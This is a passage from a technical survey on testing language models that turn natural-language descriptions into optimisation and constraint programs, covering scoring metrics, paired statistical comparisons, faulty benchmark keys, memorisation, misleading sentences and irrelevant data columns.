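Liu and colleagues also count how many sets, parameters, variables, constraints and objectives the generated formulation and the reference have in common. They compare only the number of each type. Two constraints match two constraints, whatever they contain. *Precision* P is the number of matches divided by the number of entities in the generated formulation, and *recall* R is the same number divided by the number in the reference. The score combines them:

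F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The workshop's AMPL code has two variables, one objective and two constraints. Adding either limit on chairs as a third constraint gives P = 5/6, R = 1 and F1 = 0.91. Using 35 for tables or swapping the labour figures gives an F1 of 1.00. A correct formulation that declares the problem's seven figures as named parameters would score only 0.59 against this reference. Such differences in style can depend on the version of the problem. Liu and colleagues noticed that language models tended to write figures straight into the constraints when the figures were in the text, but declared parameters when they were in data tables.

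Refai and Ahmed compare the constraints themselves. Constraint precision is the share of generated constraints that are correct, and constraint recall is the share of reference constraints that the system reproduced. If the reference for the workshop includes x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0, a formulation that adds either limit on chairs has a precision of 4/5 and a recall of 1. In their aircraft example, the system produced three constraints and matched two of the four constraints in the reference, so precision was 2/3 and recall was 1/2. They calculate the same two figures for decision variables.

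In their experiments, solutions tended to be good when constraint recall was high, and precision mattered less. This finding comes from four problems and three language models, without distractors. Precision deserves more attention in a distractor test because spurious constraints lower it but leave recall unchanged. However, harmless constraints lower it too. In a knapsack problem, where the goal is to pack the most valuable items within a weight limit, Llama 3.1 often added an unnecessary "not less than zero" condition. Its precision dropped to 0.66, although the answer was correct.

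For wrong coefficients, Refai and Ahmed use the root mean squared error, which is the square root of the average squared difference. Their formula for objectives compares optimal values across problem instances:

√[ (1/n) Σ (Aᵢ − Oᵢ)² ]

On the single workshop problem, this gives 100 for both the 50-chair limit and the wrong earnings figure, even though the limit doesn't change the objective. They also describe the measure as a comparison of the two objective functions on sampled inputs, and that version is more useful. At the four corners of the workshop's feasible region, the difference is zero for the limit and about 135 for the wrong figure. They also compare matched constraints at sampled plans, but spurious and missing constraints don't count. Testers should put matched constraints on the same scale first, because otherwise x + y/2 ≤ 50 appears to differ from 2x + y ≤ 100, although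 both allow the same plans.

ModelEquivBench, the program by Zhu and Xu that compares feasible regions, avoids a single score. It would separate the three workshop errors as follows:

| Error | Feasible region | Ranking of plans by the objective | Optimal value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds y ≤ 70 | Smaller | Same | Same |
| Adds y ≤ 50 | Smaller | Same | Different |
| Uses 35 for tables | Same | Different | Different |

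Zhu and Xu applied the program to formulations by three language models. Among the formulations it could read, it proved at least one disagreement with the reference in 49 of 334 by GPT-5.4, 35 of 156 by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 25 of 196 by Qwen3.5. These are minimum counts, because the program leaves a comparison undecided when it cannot prove the answer. The tester should report the undecided and unreadable cases for both versions of the problems, because if a distractor makes more formulations unreadable, the remaining ones are no longer a fair sample.

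A language model can also judge the formulation. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini compare each one with the reference and score it from 0 to 10. In the comparison with human grades mentioned earlier, the rank correlation was 0.39. The linear correlation was 0.30, so the judge's scores accounted for about 9% of the variation in the human grades. All the formulations came from one fairly strong language model, Claude Opus 4.6, so their quality may have varied little, which tends to lower a correlation. Even so, this judge is too weak to decide whether a particular formulation changed from right to wrong.

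A judge's errors mostly add noise if they are unrelated to the distractor, and a large test can still estimate the average loss of accuracy. But if the distractor misleads both the system and the judge, the judge approves the spurious constraint and the error is not counted. Testers can reduce this risk by showing the judge the reference formulation and the original description, without the added sentence.

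### Paired comparison

A *paired comparison* scores the same problems in original and altered form and counts which ones change. Take an invented test on NL4Opt's 289 problems, scored by answer matching:

| | Altered version right | Altered version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Original right** | 220 | 20 |
| **Original wrong** | 6 | 43 |

Accuracy falls from 240 problems to 226, or from 83.0% to 78.2%. The net loss is 14 problems, or 4.8 percentage points.

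To judge whether chance could explain this, the tester needs only the 26 problems that changed. If the distractor had no effect, each would be as likely to turn right as to turn wrong, like the toss of a coin. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 20 to 6, in either direction, is

2 × [C(26,0) + C(26,1) + … + C(26,6)] / 2²⁶ ≈ 0.009

where C(26,k) is the number of ways to choose k problems out of 26. This calculation is the exact form of McNemar's test. An approximate 95% interval for the loss runs from 1.4 to 8.3 points.

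If a tester treated the two accuracy figures as results from separate sets of problems, the p-value would be about 0.14, and the tester might conclude that accuracy had not fallen. A paired test is more sensitive here because most problems are clearly easy or clearly hard for the system, and comparing results on the same problem cancels out those differences.

The same net loss can also come from different behaviour. If 60 problems had turned wrong and 46 had turned right, accuracy would still have dropped by 4.8 points, but the probability would be about 0.2 and the system's answers would have been far less stable. Studies should therefore publish all four counts and, on small benchmarks, say what the test could have detected. If fewer than six problems change, the probability stays above 0.05 even when they all change in the same direction.

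### Stable averages

Large changes in both directions occur in practice, at least on general knowledge and reasoning questions. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put meaningless text, about 21,000 characters of random letter strings, in front of questions from four public test sets. They asked each question 20 times without the text and 20 times with it, using ten different texts.

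For each question i, let Δᵢ be the share of correct answers with the text minus the share without it. The average of Δᵢ is the ordinary change in accuracy. Zhang and colleagues add two measures. *Instability* is the average of |Δᵢ|, so gains and losses cannot cancel. *Worst-tail degradation* is the average loss among the tenth of questions that suffered most. These are some results, in percentage points, on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from many subjects:

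| Language model | Change in accuracy | Instability | Loss in the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| Grok 4.20, without reasoning | +0.1 | 5.4 | 21.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 |
| Mistral Large 3 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |

Grok's overall accuracy barely changed, but it fell by more than 21 points on the worst-affected tenth of questions. Some of this drop would appear even if the text had no effect, because 20 attempts give only a rough estimate of accuracy and the worst-affected tenth always includes some questions whose scores fell by chance. Zhang and colleagues estimated the drop due to chance by resampling the attempts made without the text, and subtracted it from the instability and worst-tail figures above.

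The affected questions differed between language models, and on MMLU-Pro the average correlation between the models' changes was 0.00. A tester therefore can't assume that problems fragile for one model will be fragile for another. Even ten tokens of nonsense, roughly the length of a short sentence, caused measurable instability.

None of the questions asked for an optimisation model, and the language models in the table either did no reasoning or used the lowest reasoning setting. Formulation systems usually write out intermediate steps, which should help. When Zhang and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to reason step by step, its accuracy loss in the worst tenth on MMLU-Pro fell from 19.7 to 6.4 points. With GPT-5.4 at high reasoning effort, calculation errors largely disappeared, but the language model still sometimes solved the wrong problem or applied the wrong rule. These remaining errors most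 resemble a faulty formulation, since a solver does the calculation.

### Wrong reference answers

All these comparisons assume the reference is right. For their survey, Xiao and colleagues had 11 experts look for faulty problems in the public benchmarks, and at least three experts confirmed each one. The experts found descriptions with logical errors, badly defined parameters that made a problem unsolvable, and incorrect answers. In *OptiMind*, a team of optimisation specialists reviewed three harder benchmarks four times over a month.

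| Benchmark | Faulty, according to Xiao and colleagues | Needing correction or clarification, according to *OptiMind* |
|---|---|---|
| NL4Opt | at least 26.4% | not reviewed |
| NLP4LP | at least 21.7% | not reviewed |
| Mamo, easy | at least 8.1% | not reviewed |
| Mamo, complex | at least 23.7% | 51% |
| IndustryOR | at least 54.0% | 50% |

The two counts for the complex Mamo problems differ widely, perhaps because *OptiMind* also counted texts that only needed clarification. Correcting such faults raised accuracy from 40–60% on the original releases to 70–90%, with the same language model and method.

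Corrected collections are often smaller. *Solver-Informed RL* (2025) used 245 NL4Opt problems instead of 289, and slides by Chen and colleagues list 642 easy and 203 complex problems for Mamo. Only 44 problems were removed from NL4Opt, but Xiao and colleagues considered 76 or more faulty, so the smaller set must still contain some of those problems, whether repaired or not.

Wrong reference answers usually make the measured loss of accuracy smaller than the real one. Suppose a system correctly formulates 90% of the original problems and 80% of the altered ones, but 26.4% of the reference answers are wrong and no formulation matches them. The measured accuracy is then 66.2% on the original problems and 58.9% on the altered ones, a loss of 7.4 points instead of the real 10.

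A faulty key can also reverse the result for a single problem. Suppose the workshop problem's key were 2,500 because somebody had added a 50-chair limit. A system that formulated the original correctly would fail, and if it then took the limit from a distractor in the altered version, it would pass. The test would record an improvement. It would record a loss if a system made the key's mistake on the original text but formulated the altered text correctly. Comparing accuracy on altered versions of the 245 corrected problems with a published score on the original 289 can also produce a false loss or gain, since the two sets differ in more than the distractor. The original and altered versions need the same problems and the same corrected answers.

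### Memorised problems

The benchmarks have been public for years, and language models may have seen them in training. Chen and colleagues consider this likely for fixed collections of problems, and Liu and colleagues say they cannot rule it out for theirs. Neither group measured how much prior exposure affected the scores.

Memorisation can exaggerate a loss of accuracy. If a system recalls the formulation for the original wording but has to work one out when the wording changes, its accuracy falls because a familiar cue is gone, even if the new text is no harder. Memorisation can also hide a loss that would matter with a client's new problem. A system that recognises the workshop problem despite an added sentence may repeat the known formulation without working out whether the sentence is relevant.

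The tester can change the figures in both versions and solve the reference again, so that remembering the optimal value no longer helps the language model, though remembering the problem's structure still would. New problems are safer, and a generator like Chen and colleagues' can supply them with answers. The sentence about the canal is also a useful control, because it changes the familiar wording without adding a misleading figure. Testers can also ask the model to complete the text of a published problem, a check used in one of the tests with misleading sentences.

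### Variation between runs

Language models can give different answers to the same prompt, so some problems change between right and wrong without any edit. Suppose the system solves each of 52 of the 289 problems half the time and always gets the same result on the others. Two runs on the unaltered text would then differ on 26 problems on average, as many as changed in the invented test above. The evidence of distraction in that test would therefore be the uneven split, 20 against 6, rather than the number of changes, because random changes are equally likely in either direction.

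In this example, the net difference between two identical runs would typically be about 5 problems and could easily reach 10, or 3.5 points. With a single run, a real loss of 2 points could therefore go unnoticed or look like 5. Running the original text twice shows how many changes to expect without a distractor.

Some tests alter only the problems that a system solved in its first run. This exaggerates the loss, because the result on those problems can only stay the same or get worse. About 26 of the 52 unstable problems would be among the 240 solved at first, and about 13 of those 26 would fail in a second run on the same text. The measured loss would therefore be more than 5% even with no distractors added. Testers can avoid this by keeping the problems that the system got wrong, or by choosing the solved ones in one run and measuring original accuracy again in another.

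Published studies handle repetition differently. Liu and colleagues allowed one attempt per task at a temperature of 0.1, which makes answers less random but does not guarantee identical ones. Chen and colleagues average the results of ten different problems at each level of difficulty, with one result per problem. Their average measures how well a system does on problems of that size, but not whether it would solve the same problem again.

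If the model attempts each problem several times, the tester should calculate the share of correct formulations for each version of a problem and take the difference. The problem remains the unit of analysis. Ten attempts at each of 30 problems do not give 300 independent results, because attempts at the same problem tend to succeed or fail together. Results for several distractors added to the same problem are not independent either. To test the average difference, the tester can flip the sign of each problem's difference at random, recalculate the average, and repeat this several thousand times. The share of these averages at least as far from zero as the observed one replaces the exact probability in the paired comparison.

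## Testing with misleading sentences

The main published test of misleading sentences is Pellegrino and Mauro's November 2025 study. It deals with constraint programming, which states a planning problem as variables with a limited set of possible values and rules that those values must satisfy. The rules need not be linear. A common one requires a group of variables to all have different values, like the nine cells in a Sudoku row. Many constraint programs are *satisfaction problems*, which have no objective, so any plan that satisfies every rule is a full answer. A misleading sentence can therefore lead a system to add an objective where none belongs, an error that cannot occur in the workshop problem.

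The ten published problems came from CSPLib, a public library of constraint problems, and Pellegrino and Mauro added Sudoku because it is widely known. They gave GPT-4, Claude 4 and DeepSeek-R1 every problem in three versions: the original, the same problem in a new setting, and the new setting with a distractor. Each language model had one attempt at each version, at temperature 0, and wrote its formulation in MiniZinc, a language for constraint programs. Pellegrino and Mauro judged by hand whether each of the 99 formulations was correct, and recorded separately whether the code ran. A constraint meant to express the right rule could count as correct even if a coding mistake stopped the code from running.

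| Correct formulations, out of 11 | Original | New setting | New setting and distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 | 11 | 8 | 2 |
| GPT-4 | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10 | 8 | 5 |

Working code was less common. Claude 4's code ran for 6 of the original problems, 7 in the new setting and 2 with the distractor. DeepSeek-R1's code ran for 6 of the original problems and 4 with the distractor. The study did not allow the models to run their code, read the error message and try again. Formulation systems can usually do this, so some of these failures would be easy to repair.

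A paired comparison of the second and third versions shows the effect of the distractors more clearly, as 12 of the 33 formulations went from right to wrong and none went from wrong to right. Claude 4 accounts for six of the changes, and GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 for three each. Results got worse on seven of the eleven problems and better on none. The probability that all seven would change in the same direction by chance is 2/2⁷ ≈ 0.016. The new settings alone made results worse on five problems and better on none, for which the same probability is about 0.06. Eleven problems are therefore just enough to detect the effect of these distractors but too few to rank the three language models.

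### Four of the problems

Presenting Sudoku as a puzzle about queens on a board caused no errors, and GPT-4 even identified it as a form of Sudoku. Pellegrino and Mauro then reworded the aim to include the word "maximise". All three language models turned the puzzle into an optimisation problem, and all three were marked wrong. They suspect that this one word caused the change, because the rest of the text still described a puzzle that only needs a valid arrangement.

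The language models misjudged the type of problem, but this may do little practical harm. A working formulation that keeps all of Sudoku's rules can only return valid grids, whatever it maximises. One that allows empty cells and maximises the number of queens would also return a valid grid, because the largest possible number is 81 and any board with 81 queens that obeys the rules is a valid grid.

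The car sequencing problem is to find an order in which a factory can build cars with different options, such as a sunroof, when each workstation can fit its option to only so many cars in a row. Pellegrino and Mauro changed the cars to knapsacks with accessories, and all three language models failed even before any distractor was added. The factory must build a set number of each type, but the models used a single number for all the knapsacks. None of them had made this mistake with cars. The new text has the phrase "a certain number of different knapsacks", where the original has "a number of cars are to be produced". Neither phrase makes clear that each type has its own number, so the models may have got this right for cars because the car problem was in their training data. A person who had never seen the problem might misread the knapsack text too.

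According to the distractor, the company wanted to "maximise the amount of items each knapsack can contain", and all three language models then made this the objective. The distractor clearly affected what they wrote, but all three formulations were already wrong before it was added, so this problem adds nothing to the measured loss of accuracy.

In the template design problem, a printer wants to meet an order with as few printing templates as possible. Changing the setting from boxes to advertisement panels made little difference. The distractor was a warning that, because of misalignment during cutting, "some panel arrangements may not be feasible". Claude 4 and GPT-4 added constraints for misalignment, although the text didn't specify which arrangements were affected. DeepSeek-R1 left the sentence out and explained that the text contained no specific constraints. A good analyst would have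 done much the same, but would also have asked the printer which arrangements cause trouble.

In the social golfers problem, the goal is to schedule as many weeks of play as possible without any two golfers sharing a group more than once. The new setting replaced the golfers with researchers working in teams. The distractor was a statement that there were eight scientists in each of four research areas, and that the coordinator wanted teams to be "as interdisciplinary as possible, ideally having one scientist from each area". All three language models added a constraint for this. Pellegrino and Mauro counted modelling this preference as an error, as they did for the wish for evenly spaced visits.

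Such a constraint could shorten the schedule. With 32 scientists in teams of four, each scientist meets three colleagues a week and has 31 to meet, so the schedule can last at most ten weeks. If every team must have one scientist from each area, each scientist can meet only the 24 colleagues from other areas, and the schedule can last at most eight weeks. A strict requirement therefore conflicts with the stated goal of maximising the number of weeks, although a schedule that ignored the sentence would probably not satisfy the coordinator. The result is also weak evidence about two of the three language models, GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1, because they had already got the original problem wrong by leaving out that goal.

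### Would a careful analyst have modelled the sentence?

The same question applies to all eleven distractors. The last column below gives a judgement of how a careful analyst would react. The three numbers show how many of the three language models were correct on the original, in the new setting, and with the distractor.

| Problem and new setting | What the distractor added | Correct | A careful analyst would probably |
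|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku as queens on a board | "Maximise" in the aim | 3, 3, 0 | Perhaps add a harmless objective |
| Car sequencing as knapsacks | A wish to maximise the contents | 3, 0, 0 | Ask whether this is a goal |
| Template design as advertisement panels | Misalignment may rule out arrangements | 3, 3, 1 | Ask which ones |
| Quasigroup existence as delivery drones | A need for balanced workloads | 3, 3, 3 | Leave it out |
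| Secret shopper as law enforcement | Personal workload limits and evenly spaced visits | 2, 0, 0 | Ask for the limits |
| Low autocorrelation sequence as a rhythm | Repeated beats reinforce each other | 3, 3, 2 | Ask how this should count |
| Golomb ruler as signal beacons | Beacons differ in range and cost | 3, 2, 1 | Leave it out |
| All-interval series as DNA samples | A wish to avoid large jumps | 3, 3, 3 | Leave it out |
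| Vessel loading as an art gallery | Striking works should hang near the entrance and windows | 3, 2, 0 | Treat it as a goal and ask how to measure it |
| Perfect square as a park | A wish to minimise unused areas | 3, 2, 0 | Perhaps add a harmless objective |
| Social golfers as research teams | Teams should mix research areas | 1, 1, 0 | Include it as a preference |

Only three of the eleven sentences are clearly safe to ignore. The drone problem requires each drone to visit every zone once, so they already make equal numbers of deliveries. In the beacon problem, all the beacons must be placed, so their total cost is fixed. In the DNA problem, every size of jump must occur exactly once, so no valid plan can avoid the large ones. Most of the other sentences express a wish or mention a limit without giving its value. The secret shopper text, for example, mentions a personal workload limit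 for each agent but gives no number. The rhythm text says that the composer "must also take this behaviour into account", yet the study counted a formulation as correct if it ignored this instruction.

Of the 12 formulations that went from right to wrong, some have much more serious errors than others. Five of them, in Sudoku and the park problem, turned a satisfaction problem into an optimisation problem. The park problem is to fill a large square exactly with smaller squares whose areas add up to its own. The unused area is zero only when every small square has been placed, so minimising it leads to the same plan. Another change, Claude 4's constraint on research teams, is at least partly defensible.

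The remaining six are harder to excuse. Claude 4 and GPT-4 invented constraints for misalignment. Claude 4 also modelled the cost of the beacons and required a balance of positive and negative beats in the rhythm. In the gallery problem, Claude 4 and DeepSeek-R1 ignored the wish about striking artworks but added a "reserved area" that the text never mentioned. This constraint appeared when the distractor was present but didn't copy its content, so a tester who searched the formulation only for the distractor's terms would have missed it.

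Pellegrino and Mauro warn that their versions may not be equivalent and that some of the differences may reflect ambiguous language rather than weaker reasoning. From the table, the second caveat appears to apply to a large share of their distractors. The study still shows that wording can change what these language models formulate, but the fall from 22 correct formulations to 10 overstates how often the distractors led them into mistakes a competent person would have avoided.

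### Explicit formulas

Some descriptions included an explicit mathematical definition, which Pellegrino and Mauro kept when they changed the setting. They give the quasigroup, all-interval and low autocorrelation problems as examples, and the language models performed far better on these three.

| Correct formulations | Original | New setting | New setting and distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three problems with an explicit formula | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 | 8 of 9 |
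| The other eight problems | 21 of 24 | 13 of 24 | 2 of 24 |

Pellegrino and Mauro conclude that a formula anchors the formulation. This is plausible, since a formula states what the task requires without relying on the story around it. In the low autocorrelation problem, the task is to choose a sequence of values S₀ to Sₙ₋₁, each +1 or −1, that makes

Σₖ (S₀Sₖ + S₁Sₖ₊₁ + … + Sₙ₋₁₋ₖSₙ₋₁)²

as small as possible, where k runs from 1 to n − 1. The language model can copy this objective directly. A remark about how loud repeated beats sound on a drum does not change any of its terms, and GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 kept to the formula.

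Claude 4 had the same formula but still added its balance constraint. For a sequence of four beats, the best choice is +1, +1, +1, −1, which gives a sum of 1² + 0² + (−1)² = 2. If balance means equal numbers of positive and negative beats, this choice is ruled out, and the best remaining one is +1, +1, −1, −1, which gives 1² + (−2)² + (−1)² = 6. Including a formula in the text can therefore keep the objective correct without stopping a language model from adding constraints.

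The evidence for the protective effect is weaker than it appears in the table. In the drone and DNA problems, where all three language models ignored the distractor, the added wish could not have changed the set of valid plans, so the models may have left it out for that reason, with or without a formula. The rhythm problem is the only formula problem with an added sentence that could have affected the answer, and one model failed it. Two problems included a wish for balanced workloads, which allows a rough comparison, although the two texts differ in many other ways. All three models ignored the wish in the drone problem, which had a formula, while Claude 4 and GPT-4 modelled it in the secret shopper problem, which was described in words.

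A tester could check this by writing each problem with and without its formula and adding the same distractor to both versions. For the workshop, one version would ask how to earn the most, and the other would add "that is, make 40x + 30y as large as possible, where x is the number of tables and y the number of chairs". If the slogan about minimum cost misled a system only in the first version, the formula probably prevented the error in the second. Pellegrino and Mauro advise users to treat a prompt as a specification, and someone who already knows the objective loses little by writing it out. The advice helps less with a client's documents, because the formulation system is supposed to turn the client's words into formulas itself.

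### The completion test for memorisation

CSPLib has been public since 1999, so Pellegrino and Mauro tested whether the language models had memorised its problems by asking them to finish the descriptions of eleven. Claude 4 finished five correctly, GPT-4 four and DeepSeek-R1 six. All three models completed Sudoku, car sequencing, the Golomb ruler and social golfers. None completed template design, quasigroup existence, secret shopper or the all-interval series.

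A correct completion is good evidence that a language model has seen the problem before, especially if it reproduces details that can't be guessed from the opening. Failure is much weaker evidence that the problem is new to the model, which may have learnt it from a textbook or published code without retaining the CSPLib wording. The test also checks for memorised descriptions, although a memorised formulation would affect the scores more. Pellegrino and Mauro accept that they can only estimate memorisation indirectly without access to the training data.

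They interpret their results as a sign that familiarity helps language models formulate problems correctly. Grouping the formulations by whether the same language model had completed the description gives a less certain picture:

| Correct formulations | Original | New setting | New setting and distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description completed | 13 of 15 | 9 of 15 | 1 of 15 |
| Description not completed | 17 of 18 | 13 of 18 | 9 of 18 |

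If memory had produced the high scores on the original texts, accuracy there should have been higher for the completed problems, but it was slightly lower. Accuracy on the completed problems did fall more once the text changed, which fits the loss of a familiar cue. However, eight of the nine correct formulations at the bottom right come from the three problems with explicit formulas. Without those problems, the counts with a distractor are 1 of 14 and 1 of 10, which are too small and too close to support a conclusion.

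Individual responses are more informative than the completion counts. Car sequencing is the clearest sign of harm from memorisation, because the language models handled a vague phrase correctly in the famous version and failed when a similar phrase described knapsacks. In the beacons problem, by contrast, knowledge of the original seems to have protected DeepSeek-R1 from the distractor. It identified the Golomb ruler behind the new story, referred to it again when the distractor appeared, and kept its correct formulation.

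### The missing version and the effect of new settings

None of the eleven problems appeared in its original wording with only a distractor added. A full design would test four versions of each problem: the original, the original with a distractor, the new setting, and the new setting with a distractor. Without the second version, nobody can tell whether the distractors would also have misled the language models on familiar text, or whether they had so much effect only because the setting was unfamiliar too. DeepSeek-R1's reliance on the Golomb ruler suggests that familiar wording could reduce the effect. Two of the eleven problems, car sequencing and secret shopper, also couldn't show any further loss from distractors, because every language model had already failed them in the new setting.

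There is better evidence on new settings alone. Duchnowski, Pavlick and Koller (2025), in *A Knapsack by Any Other Name*, took three standard problems and wrote each one in textbook language and in three everyday settings, with no distractors. They generated 150 random sets of figures for each problem and used the same sets in every setting. In graph colouring, the task is to colour the points of a network with as few colours as possible so that linked points differ. One everyday version asks a teacher to divide students into as few groups as possible while keeping friends apart. In one part of the study, language models worked as formulation systems and wrote Python code that passed a MILP to a solver. GPT-4o's results were:

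| Problem | Solved in textbook wording | Solved in everyday settings, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring | 56.0% | 12.2% |
| Knapsack | 89.3% | 81.8% |
| Travelling salesman | 86.0% | 48.9% |

A new setting can therefore lower scores a lot or only a little, depending on the problem. It can even raise them, as when Llama 3.1's score on graph colouring rose from 14.0% to 34.7%. Duchnowski and colleagues also found no systematic fall for DeepSeek-R1 or for Qwen3 in its reasoning mode, though both could still lose more than 20 points in particular settings. The 150 sets of figures give precise scores for each text, but there are only nine everyday texts, so the averages depend heavily on how those were written.

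In Pellegrino and Mauro's study, too, 8 of the 20 losses between the original and the third version came before any distractor was added. However, Chen and colleagues tested rewritten descriptions with the same mathematical structure and found that difficult wording does not always reduce accuracy.

### Newer language models and other benchmarks

GPT-4, Claude 4 and DeepSeek-R1 are all old as of October 2026. Current systems that reason at length may do better, because DeepSeek-R1, which Duchnowski and colleagues describe as trained specifically for reasoning, kept the most formulations correct when distractors were added. But it led the others by only two or three problems, which is weak evidence, and it still made mistakes in the gallery and research-team problems, so reasoning did not remove the weakness.

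No one appears to have published a replication with 2026 language models or a test that adds misleading sentences to NL4Opt problems. *Improving Constraint Models with LLM Agents* (2026), a July workshop paper, cites the study but is about improving constraint formulations. Song and Cohen (2025) also built a benchmark from CSPLib problems, but added paraphrases, not distractors. *The First Step of Decision Making* (2026) alters planning problems by inserting errors and expressions of doubt, which a system should notice rather than ignore. In the closest test of a 2026 language model, Liu and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 scored lower when they added irrelevant attributes, but these were columns in the data, not misleading sentences.

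NL4Opt would suit a replication because its problems are short and numerous. They already have objectives, so the word "maximise" would have to refer to something else, as in "The owner hopes the new showroom will maximise the number of visitors". Suppose adding such a sentence turned 6% of the problems from right to wrong and 1% from wrong to right. Among 289 problems, that would be about 17 changes against 3. If the sentence had no effect, a split at least this uneven would have a probability of about 0.003. Among eleven problems, the same rates would produce fewer than one change on average, so a study as small as Pellegrino and Mauro's would probably miss the loss.

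## Testing with irrelevant figures and data columns

Most of Pellegrino and Mauro's distractors were wishes expressed in words. A planner's files also contain correct figures that are relevant only to other decisions, such as list prices, last season's results or the running time of a machine with plenty of spare capacity. In NLData2Opt, Liu and colleagues add such figures to optimisation problems as extra columns of data. Studies of arithmetic word problems have added irrelevant sentences since 2023, and they give more detail on which features of a sentence cause errors.

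### How NLData2Opt works

Liu and colleagues started from 269 NLP4LP problems, 647 easy Mamo problems and 210 complex ones. They made nine versions of each, or just over 10,000 tasks. One version has all the figures in the text. In the other eight, the text describes the problem without figures and a set of tables supplies them. For the workshop, one of the tables might look like this:

```
product, unit_profit, labour_hours, wood_units, list_price, machine_hours
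table,   40,          2,            1,          90,         3
chair,   30,          1,            1,          75,         2
```

The last two columns are irrelevant, because the manager's note asks about profit and limits only labour and wood. Liu and colleagues call such columns irrelevant attributes. The eight versions with tables consist of four settings, each with and without these columns:

| Setting | What the language model has to do | Workshop example |
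|---|---|---|
| Separate data | Find each parameter in the tables | Read 40 and 30 from the profit column |
| Derivation | Calculate a parameter from other figures | A table sells for 70 and costs 30 to make |
| One forecast | Estimate a missing parameter from at least seven past values | Predict next month's labour hours |
| Several forecasts | Do the same for two or more parameters | Predict labour hours and wood |

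For the forecasts, a language model removed the true value and wrote a history leading up to it, sometimes with seasonal swings, sudden jumps, gaps or outliers. The reference answer still uses the original value, so a tested model can lose points for a sensible forecast that is slightly off.

Each language model had one attempt to write the optimisation model and its data file in AMPL, without running or repairing the code. Six of the ten language models were proprietary: GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6. The other four were Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Ministral 3 8B and Mistral Large. Liu and colleagues also tested three specialised formulation systems built on small or old language models. They tested all thirteen on a random 15% of the problems, and three of the ten language models on the full benchmark as well.

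### Scores with and without the extra columns

The results on the full benchmark are more reliable. The table shows partial-credit execution scores from 0 to 100. Each entry is a simple average over NLP4LP, easy Mamo and complex Mamo, and the arrows show the change when the irrelevant columns are added.

| Setting, full benchmark | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
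| Text only | 72.7 | 6.6 | 22.2 |
| Separate data | 69.3 → 61.1 | 37.9 → 34.4 | 30.5 → 21.5 |
| Derivation | 49.0 → 40.2 | 20.8 → 17.1 | 16.1 → 9.2 |
| One forecast | 57.2 → 46.9 | 23.5 → 23.0 | 19.5 → 12.3 |
| Several forecasts | 56.1 → 39.0 | 25.6 → 23.5 | 17.7 → 9.7 |

The score fell in 35 of the 36 comparisons, which covered three language models, four settings and three sets of problems. The exception was GPT-4o mini on easy Mamo problems with one forecast. GPT-4o mini's drops were small throughout, probably because most of its formulations failed even without the extra columns.

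The size of the loss also depended on the problem set. With separate data, Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 70.8 to 54.5 on NLP4LP but only from 72.4 to 70.7 on the complex Mamo problems. Chance could easily produce the second change, since there were only 210 problems. With several forecasts, the model lost 19 points on those same complex problems. Difficult problems are therefore not consistently more or less vulnerable.

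The other language models' scores are much less certain because they come only from the 15% subset, which has about 40 NLP4LP problems. The derivation column here covers only the easy Mamo problems.

| Language model, 15% subset | Separate data | Derivation | One forecast | Several forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.5 → 62.0 | 56.0 → 47.8 | 48.6 → 44.2 | 49.7 → 44.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54.6 → 39.5 | 21.5 → 27.6 | 44.1 → 50.1 | 47.3 → 42.9 |
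| GPT-4o | 46.7 → 50.8 | 32.8 → 28.3 | 50.2 → 49.2 | 52.7 → 51.7 |
| Mistral Large | 19.7 → 17.9 | 9.2 → 3.4 | 19.4 → 7.9 | 23.7 → 19.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0 → 17.5 | 0.0 → 2.5 | 21.8 → 12.3 | 12.8 → 12.3 |

Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 3 8B scored close to zero almost everywhere, so their scores could hardly fall. Most of the other scores fell, but some rose, and a few of the rises are hard to believe. GPT-4o went from 15.0 to 62.7 on NLP4LP when the irrelevant columns were added to the separate data. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored exactly zero on every set of text-only problems, although much weaker language models solved many of them. Output format failures are a likelier explanation than poor formulation. A language model converted each answer into AMPL files before the solver ran, and an answer scored zero if this conversion failed.

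The text-only scores have a similar problem. GPT-4o mini scored 81.8 on the NLP4LP problems in the subset but 1.3 on all of NLP4LP. If both scores came from the same outputs, the subset alone would have raised the full score to about 12, so the two runs must have differed in some other way. The text-only scores of GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B on easy Mamo problems have the same inconsistency. The two models' apparent improvement when the figures moved into tables is therefore not evidence that tables help.

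### Separating the columns from the other difficulties

Claude Opus 4.6 is the only language model with consistent text-only scores and results on the full benchmark, so its scores give the best estimate of how much each difficulty lowers performance. Moving the figures into tables lowered its score by 3.4 points on average. Its score fell by 10.5 points on the easy Mamo problems but rose by nearly 2 on the complex ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that tables may make complicated problems clearer.

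When the data was already given separately, adding irrelevant columns lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by a further 8.2 points. The drop was larger when the model had to work out a figure that the tables didn't supply directly: 20.3 points for calculating a parameter, 12.1 for making one forecast and 13.2 for making several.

Language models also made errors that resemble distraction when they had to derive figures. When several figures had to be added up, they sometimes wrote a separate constraint for each. For example, if the workshop's 100 hours consisted of 60 from employees and 40 from apprentices, a model might limit each group's hours separately instead of limiting the total. Some formulations contained spurious constraints even though the calculation was correct, so arithmetic errors alone do not explain low scores in this setting.

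The forecasting settings need a further check, because irrelevant columns might make the forecast less accurate without affecting the formulation. Liu and colleagues replaced the language models' forecasts with the true values, which removes forecasting error. Judging by the scores, they probably did this on the subset.

| True values supplied | One forecast | Several forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.1 → 65.4 | 62.6 → 59.0 |
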